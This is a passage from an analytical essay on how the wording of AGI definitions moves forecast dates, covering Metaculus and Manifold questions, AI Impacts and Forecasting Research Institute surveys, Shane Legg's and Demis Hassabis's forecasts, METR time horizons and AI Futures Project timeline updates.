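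The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, nearly a year earlier than that. On this rough calculation, other news made forecasters expect the system sooner, even though the published date moved later. The calculation may overstate the effect of waiting, because a system that already exists could still make the question resolve to a past date. Forecasters therefore have reason to keep some of the probability they gave to earlier dates.

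Waiting has much less effect on the forecast for the stricter question. In October 2025, its forecasters put only a quarter of their probability on dates before October 2028, so little of it was on dates that had passed by July 2026. This helps explain how the two medians could move in opposite directions on the same platform.

Those opposite movements also suggest that forecasters had not lost confidence in AI progress, because a loss of confidence should have moved the stricter median later too. Some may have had narrower doubts, such as whether any model would soon explore all 24 rooms.

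People betting on the weaker question often had more doubts about its rules than about the technology. On Manifold, one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game and the single-system requirement. Another wrote that only the Turing test, which he thought trivial, and the single-system requirement remained. A third replied that AI had not solved the Atari game to the required standard.

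A trader also asked what would happen if no one tried the Loebner test and experts disagreed about whether a model would pass. The market's creator, who had chosen to rely on expert opinion instead of Metaculus's exact criteria, replied that he basically expected such a system to be weak AGI, but was betting against it because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it as such.

Such obstacles existed well before August 2025, so they cannot explain a later change by themselves, but they may have become more important as models improved. The end of the contest hardly mattered while no chatbot could fool a judge for 25 minutes, but once one might be able to, the date depends on whether anybody organises a test.

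The long wait for a result is a weaker explanation. The question can stay open until 2200, so a forecaster may see little reason to revise an old prediction. But neglected predictions would keep the median where it was rather than push it later.

The median then moved almost a year earlier between July and October 2026, which the passage of time cannot explain. The median for the stricter question moved nearly two years earlier over the same period, so the cause was probably news about AI in general, not about the Atari game or the Loebner Prize. Astra's release in September is an obvious candidate, although the medians alone don't show what changed forecasters' minds.

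By October, the Metaculus forecast for the weaker question still put a 25% probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected judges to decide later that Astra or another existing system had already qualified, while others may not have updated their predictions.

### A contest that no longer exists

The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* says that year's format was dramatically different and had no judges. Anyone who wants to test a new model must therefore recreate the older format, decide who counts as a suitable judge and persuade Metaculus that the result is equivalent.

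Two years after that last contest, Metaculus asked forecasters *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Only five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus lists the question as resolved "Ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, about a month after it opened, so no date was judged right or wrong.

Far more people answered Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*. It closed with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%, and in December 2024 it was still unresolved.

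One remedy is to appoint judges in advance. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, calls such a group a "resolution council" and suggests using one for questions that would otherwise be hard to settle. The stricter Metaculus question comes close to having one, because a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can resolve it without a demonstration or a statement from a developer. On the weaker question, the experts vote only if there is a dispute, so someone must first claim that a system qualifies.

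A council makes a question more likely to get an answer, but forecasters then have to predict how the council's members will think. During a delay, a developer may also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, before anyone can check whether it qualifies.

### The arithmetic of bundled criteria

A question with four criteria resolves on the date of the last one met. Suppose a forecaster gives each criterion an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2028. The chance that all four are met depends on how closely they are linked:

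- If they are independent, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.
- If they are perfectly correlated, so that a system that meets one meets them all, it is 80%.

The true figure probably lies between the two. A better model is likely to improve on all four tasks, so the results are correlated. But a developer that trains its model to admit to being an AI makes the Turing test harder to pass without affecting the model's SAT score.

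Suppose there is also only a 50% chance that, by then, anyone runs the necessary tests or a developer vouches for its system. That halves both figures, to about 20% if the criteria are independent and 40% if they are perfectly correlated. The forecaster could be quite confident that a capable machine will exist by 2028 and still be right to bet against the question resolving with a date that early.

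Bundling also moves the median later. If each of four independent criteria had a 50% chance of being met by 2028, the chance of meeting all four by then would be only about 6%. The median for the bundle would be the date by which each criterion had an 84% chance, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. A newspaper reader who saw that date could easily conclude that forecasters expected slow progress on every task.

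One slow task can also determine the date on its own. If models have already done the SAT and Winograd tasks, further progress on either doesn't change the forecast. The date then depends on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a Turing test modelled on the defunct Loebner Prize, and proof that a single system can do all the tasks.

Separate forecasts for each task would show which one is responsible. In October 2025, for example, the Metaculus median for the long adversarial Turing test was four years earlier than the median for the stricter AGI question. The Turing tests in the two questions differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that forecasters saw the Turing test as only part of the difficulty. Assembling the model car probably explains some of the rest.

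### What fixed criteria can and cannot do

The strongest reason to write questions like these is that someone can eventually score the answers. If Metaculus resolves the question, others can check a forecast that gave January 2026 as the median date for weakly general AI, whereas a claim that AGI is close can be too vague ever to be wrong.

Fixed criteria also make it harder to redefine AGI after a machine meets the old definition. A critic cannot add a requirement to the Metaculus question because a chatbot did well on the SAT, but Metaculus can change the question itself. It renamed the weaker question and dropped its limit on SAT training data, and it removed the 75% minimum from the stricter one. Dropping the SAT limit was sensible, since developers seldom disclose all their training data, but the changes mean that the 2020 forecast and the latest one do not answer exactly the same question.

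The main objection to these questions is that their dates depend more on their wording than on general ability. All four tasks in the weaker question are short compared with a job, so a system could complete them and still be unable to learn an employee's work over several months. A system that did most office work could also fail because it played an Atari game badly.

Even the stricter criteria may not match what people mean by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market's creator will judge whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question is general enough to be called AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it won't be. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence. The worry is still reasonable, because a system could meet all the criteria without being able to develop new abilities for itself.

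It is also unclear how many forecasters predict when the criteria as written will be met and how many substitute their own idea of AGI, because the published medians combine both kinds of answer. Those who substitute their own idea might ignore the Loebner Prize, which would make the median a better guide to general opinion but a worse forecast of when the question will resolve.

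## Expert surveys that ask about AGI in different words

A survey can measure the effect of wording more directly than a Metaculus median if the researchers ask similar people different questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did this in October 2023, and its respondents gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same.

### Every task and every occupation

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour, which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply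 than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do a job would count even if no employer wanted one.

The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

The researchers assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about full automation. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, some participants got one question and others got the other, so hardly anyone had a reason to make the two dates consistent. Because assignment was random, the two groups should also hold similar opinions on average, so the gap must come from what the researchers asked and how they asked it rather than from who answered.

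HLMI and full automation should become possible at about the same time. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. Full automation could even become possible earlier, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. But the respondents put full automation two generations after HLMI.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know its cause. They offer several possible explanations, some of which fit the data better than others.

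Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or some other catastrophe might therefore have given later dates for full automation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the results, and his figures make it possible to check this:

| Probability | HLMI | Full automation |
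|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

Respondents gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2110 and full automation a 50% chance. Disruption alone could explain that difference if they saw a 37.5% chance of a disaster that stopped automation, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. But the same chance of disaster would put the 20% date for full automation at about 2037, when HLMI reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 0.625 = 0.2. The respondents' date was 2051. Fear of disruption may explain some of the gap, but this one probability does not explain both dates.

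The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without a specific job in mind.

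Another answer in the same survey supports this. Respondents who considered unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, gave AI a 50% chance of solving them within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years later than the survey's date for AI doing every task. The two dates may be consistent, because HLMI only has to beat human workers, who haven't solved those problems either. Still, people seem to give later dates when they have a specific difficulty in mind.

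Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. However, few seem to have been thinking mainly of physical jobs. The jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practice (56), though the question about AI researchers may have made people think of computing.

Some respondents may have imagined employers replacing every worker, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Even Sarma and colleagues, in professional work on AGI forecasts, mistakenly describe the survey's full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

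A respondent could also have a good reason to give a later date for jobs than for tasks. A machine might do each part of an accountant's work when someone sets it up, but be unable to run the accounts for a year, decide what needs doing and recover from its own mistakes. Many readers will take "task" to mean something with a clear beginning and end, although on a strict reading deciding and recovering are tasks too, and HLMI already includes them.

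The survey cannot show which explanation matters most, because the two groups received different wordings, instructions and preceding questions. A follow-up could change one of these at a time.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and combines the answers, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He worries that people will otherwise quote whichever date suits them. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. His combined figure makes selective quotation harder, but it averages over a difference that nobody has explained. If many respondents misread the question about occupations, their mistakes affect the combined date.

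### The same questions over eight years

AI Impacts has asked both questions in four surveys. Researchers answered the latest in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the 50% dates. The 2016 date for full automation, then 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2024 dates come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

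| Year of survey | HLMI | Full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has appeared four times, so it is not due to chance. The apparent trend also depends on which date is used. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI barely changed while the date for full automation moved later by 26 years, so a journalist could have reported either almost no change or a sharp loss of confidence. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and full automation by 66.

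The 2024 figures come from a weaker sample. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, compared with 15% the year before. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published, so they predate GPT-5.

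### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, from between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

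- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out manual work, allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. But it is also harder because the system has to beat very good professionals and be on sale. A footnote in the same article gives a different standard, "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best person in a profession is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who quoted the footnote would apply the forecast to a more capable machine than the one it was made for.

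Panellists forecast when the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, and then the year they expected this to happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement by then, and a median date of 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The majority rule combines a *definition by declaration* with a capability-based one, because the panellists have criteria but their votes decide. The vote could come years after the machine is built, if sceptics hold out or companies keep their best systems in-house. It could also come early, if panellists vote on a general impression without checking every occupation. The institute planned the panel to last three years, so anyone forecasting a vote in 2050 has to imagine who would be voting.

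Forecasts about a panel's opinion are easy to misreport. For an earlier survey, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. Other critics noticed that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected its report. On average, experts expected 23% of panellists to choose one particular scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. A forecaster could be certain how AI will look in 2030 and still expect the panel to split evenly over which scenario describes it.

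### What a conditional median leaves out

The 2050 date is a *conditional median*. It is the middle of the expected dates after setting aside the possibility that the panel never agrees this century. To find the ordinary median, that possibility has to go back in. The experts' other conditional dates were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and multiplying each by the 80% chance of agreement gives the overall probability:

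| Year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the values in the rows for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. Conditioning made the headline date about seven years earlier. The calculation is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions, which may not match any one expert's views.

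The gap between conditional and unconditional medians grows with doubt about whether AGI will arrive. If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century, her unconditional median is the date by which her chance, conditional on arrival this century, reaches 83%. If she gives it less than 50%, she has no unconditional median before 2100. A sceptic might give AGI only a 10% chance of ever arriving, but think that if it does, it will come through a lucky breakthrough in the next few years. His conditional median could then be 2032, which might lead a newspaper to count him as an optimist.

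AI Impacts handled "never" answers differently. Grace and colleagues included them in the calculation as 100 million years, so their HLMI date of 2042 is better compared with 2057 than with 2050. However, the 2042 date assumes that science continues undisrupted.

Wording may not explain the whole gap between the two surveys. The institute's panel was judging a machine that didn't have to do physical work, and it answered 16 months later, after a great deal of progress. Both differences should have produced an earlier date, but the panel's date was about 15 years later than the other group's. This suggests that the two groups of experts had different expectations, or that the need for a majority vote led people to give later dates.

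### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used a single judge for AGI, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months making forecasts and arguing about them in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, labels one question "Probability of Bostrom affirming AGI".

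| Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

The tournament asked for probabilities at fixed dates, so it produced no median date. The median falls between 2050 and 2100 for both groups, and linear interpolation would put it at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Only 12 to 15 experts answered, so a few different answers could have changed their figures considerably.

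Naming a judge makes a question easy to settle, provided that he is alive, willing and paying attention. Bostrom was born in 1973, so few people would expect him to be able to judge the question in 2100. Anyone forecasting for that year had to ignore this problem or guess who would replace him.

The same tournament had a question about "Advanced AI" with written criteria. The criteria resemble those of the stricter Metaculus question, with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The median dates were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Both are earlier than the rough dates for Bostrom's affirmation, so forecasters may have expected a machine to pass the tests a decade or more before Bostrom was convinced.

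After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI under another definition, in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor" or transform the world as profoundly as that would. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. Superforecasters had given Bostrom's affirmation about a 21% chance by 2050, and experts had given it 45.5%. The chance that he affirms it by 2070 must be at least as high as the chance by 2050, so both groups gave the new definition a lower chance by 2070 than their earlier forecasts implied for his affirmation.

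The wording probably caused much of that drop, since replacing all human labour is a far stricter requirement than persuading one philosopher. The later survey also had no team discussions, no rewards for accuracy and many more respondents. But the institute ran it between November 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT had just come out, which should have raised the estimates.

### Shane Legg's forecast

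Individual forecasters can avoid some of these problems by keeping the same definition for years. Shane Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has come closer to this than most. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 to a blog post from late 2011.

In 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he used "AGI" to mean a machine that could do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do" and perhaps more. He would test it on a wide range of cognitive tasks on which researchers had measured human performance. If the machine matched people on all of them, and nobody who tried could find a new task on which it fell short, he would call it AGI. He thought any remaining weakness would make no practical difference if nobody could find it.

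He gave nearly the same definition and the same odds in March 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), and added that practical deployment was "decades away" because of costs and the state of robotics. In late 2025 he began calling this threshold, a machine that can do what people typically can, "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now wanted a more specific test, in which teams of people would search for weaknesses for months with full access to the system. He reserved "full AGI" for a machine capable of the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expected it three to six years later.

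Legg in effect changed his opinion by keeping the odds at 50% for so long. Suppose that in 2011 he had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it hadn't arrived already. A 50% chance by the end of 2028 is then about 4% a year. By the start of 2026, with three years left and no AGI, the chance should have fallen to about 12%. If he had always expected most of the chance to come near the end, the drop would be smaller. Either way, a forecaster whose odds hold steady as the deadline approaches has usually seen evidence that makes AGI by that date more likely.

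On 16 September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65% amid a series of scientific results, including an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Because he kept the same definition that autumn, we can use his revision to estimate how strong he found the new evidence. His odds went from 1:1 to 65:35, or about 1.9:1. Under Bayes' rule, that is the right response to evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if AGI will meet the deadline as if it won't. The two estimates were only about two months apart, so the passage of time can't explain much of the change.

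There are still reasons for caution. Inc. Russia refers only to "AGI", without the word "minimal", and it isn't clear whether the deadline is the beginning or the end of 2028, which matters when so little time is left. Legg also works for a company that is trying to build AGI. The evidence is only loosely connected to the definition, because proving a famous conjecture is not something people typically do. In 2023 Legg thought existing benchmarks missed more ordinary abilities, such as following live video and remembering particular events. A proof is little evidence that AI has those abilities, though it could be evidence that AI will speed up research on the ones it lacks.

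In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", up to inventing general relativity or a new style of art. He also included physical skill. He thought such a system was five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036. Most of the apparent disagreement with his colleague Legg's date of 2028 came from their different definitions. Legg's "full AGI" is closer to what Hassabis described, and on Legg's timetable it would arrive in about 2031 to 2034.

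Hassabis soon began forecasting earlier dates. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts the January forecast with "2030 plus or minus a year", which Hassabis gave a few months later, and sides with the January forecast. By October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported his estimate as 2028 or 2029. He has become far more optimistic in nine months, unless he now has a more modest standard than a machine that could match Einstein, in which case part of the change is only in the definition.

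### What wording leaves unexplained

The AI Impacts surveys give the best measure of how far wording can move a forecast date, because questions were assigned to respondents at random. The difference was 50 years or more, including the effects of the instructions and the order of the questions. The way of asking matters even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a combined date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years gave one 34 years away.

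Yet a large change in wording sometimes makes almost no difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machines had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is much easier than doing every task. Hadshar lists the survey's 50% date as 2060, almost identical to the dates that AI Impacts got for HLMI in 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have reacted to the phrase "machine intelligence" and paid little attention to the details.

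Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that of the 170 respondents to a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI. People who go to AGI conferences are presumably more likely than most to think AGI is achievable. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

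Forecasts also change in response to events. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the wording stayed the same. Grace and colleagues had added four venues to the sample, but researchers from the two original venues gave answers very similar to those from the added venues. The most likely cause is therefore events in the fourteen months between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

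Researchers also disagreed when they answered the same question at the same time. When asked in 2023 for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years away, according to Adamczewski. That 43-year range is nearly as large as the 50-year gap between the median answers for HLMI (20 years) and full automation (70 years). Respondents were polarised on full automation, with one large group almost sure that it would be possible by 2100 and another almost sure that it wouldn't.

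A small survey from October 2026 found a similar split over whether AGI already exists. Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% said it could never exist. The researchers had all read the same definition and could use the same systems. Some may have disagreed about what those systems can do, and others about how wide "a wide range" has to be. Asking each researcher to name a task that current systems still fail could have distinguished these two disagreements.

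## One trend in task length, several thresholds for AGI

A forecaster can extrapolate from a measurement of what AI systems do instead of asking experts for a date. The most popular measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of time horizons for models going back to 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

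To get a date for AGI from the chart, a forecaster has to decide how long a task an AGI must be able to complete. Two forecasters who agree about the trend can choose very different lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has four steps:

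1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. When a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who already knew the code would probably need less time.

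The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that may differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

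### Ngo's t-AGI

In 2023, before METR had published any time horizons, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale. He defined a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* to do it. A one-minute AGI would beat most experts at most things they can do in a minute, and a one-month AGI would beat them at most month-long projects.

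Ngo guessed very roughly that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. That is a doubling every five and a half months, which is between METR's long-run figure and its recent ones.

A time horizon is a much narrower measure than *t*. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes half of METR's 12-hour tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A 12-hour AGI would have to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks of that length, including those in law, history and teaching.

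Both measures also treat tasks of equal length as comparable, although some are much harder for a machine. A person might take a month to read and summarise an enormous book. An engineer might also take a month to work out how to build a new kind of sensor, developing ideas that no book contains. A model might manage to summarise the book years before it could work out how to build the sensor.

### From a doubling time to a date

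If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the date at which it reaches a threshold is:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon needs log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 more doublings to reach it. At four months per doubling, that would take about 15 months, until May 2027.

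| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 2.7 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | February 2029 | April 2031 |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments expecting AGI to be far off should revise their plans once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, the shortest threshold in the table.

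Raising the threshold for AGI from tasks that take a working month to tasks that take three working years makes the tasks 36 times as long, but at four months per doubling it delays the forecast by only 21 months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast for tasks that take a working year by 22 months. So for people who trust the trend, how demanding the definition of AGI is matters about as much as the doubling time. Both effects are much smaller than the 69-year gap between the answers to two survey questions about automating all human work.

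That is true only if growth stays exponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in November 2027. It becomes infinite by June 2029, because even an unlimited number of these doublings would take only 40 months in total. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2029.

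METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But a small acceleration would have been hard to detect in that period, and AI systems were contributing much less to AI research than they do now.

### What reliability costs

An employer might not want a machine that fails half the time. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added to the chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours. Going from three hours to 16 takes 2.4 doublings. Requiring 80% success therefore delays any threshold by at least ten months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 17 months if it doubles every seven. On the faster trend, the forecast date for a horizon of one working month moves from May 2027 to about March 2028.

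The ratio was similar for GPT-5, an earlier model. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's horizons for it as two hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The shape of its curve allows a rough estimate. If Mythos Preview's curve passes through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, it reaches 99% at just under four minutes. That is eight doublings below 16 hours, so at four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would take about 32 months to reach 16 hours. Someone who thinks an AGI should be as dependable as a good bookkeeper could accept the rest of the forecast and still give a date more than two and a half years later.

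Letting a model retry tasks helps less than it would if its attempts were independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of tasks near its horizon, so no number of attempts would have taken it much above two thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and someone could recognise a correct answer, two attempts would succeed 75% of the time.

### The AI Futures forecasts of April 2026

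The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed use of the time horizon. It forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. The *automated coder* milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group defines AGI as a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

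In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months, not every five and a half. He had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

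At four months per doubling, the threefold cut alone removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months. That is roughly a third of the 18 months or so by which his median moved. The faster doubling time accounts for more, because it saves a month and a half on each of the nine or so remaining doublings. Together the two changes would account for slightly more than the whole move, so this is only a rough approximation of a model that has many more parts.

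In making this cut, Kokotajlo kept the definition of "automated coder" but changed his mind about which measurement would show that a machine had met it. A reader who saw only the new date could not tell how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from a lower requirement. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the update doesn't mention any change to his requirement.

The simple formula also gives a later date than Kokotajlo does. Mythos Preview's horizon was three hours at 80% in spring 2026. Reaching a working year from there takes 9.4 doublings, which at four months each lasts until about the middle of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was a year earlier, so he seems to have expected growth to speed up. He had already argued in a 2023 reply to Ngo that *t* would grow slowly at first and become infinite in 2027, partly because AI would begin to automate AI research.

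### Forecasts without the time horizon

By August, the group had lost confidence in this use of the chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also noted that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now preferred to measure coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

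The dates changed a lot in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. They all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

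The group gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a standard that requires less skill, so the difference in definitions can't explain why the group expects AGI so much sooner. Most of the disagreement is about how fast machines will improve.

None of the simple extrapolations in the November update uses task length. One extends Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research has been automated by AI and gives a date of late 2027. Another extends the speed-up that employees report and gives mid-2028. But if these methods all relied on the same mistaken belief about Anthropic, they would all be wrong.

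Outsiders can't check that belief properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

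The group's August model also put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. Either progress was surprising or METR's estimate was too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong, but they published within a week and warn that the new work may contain errors.

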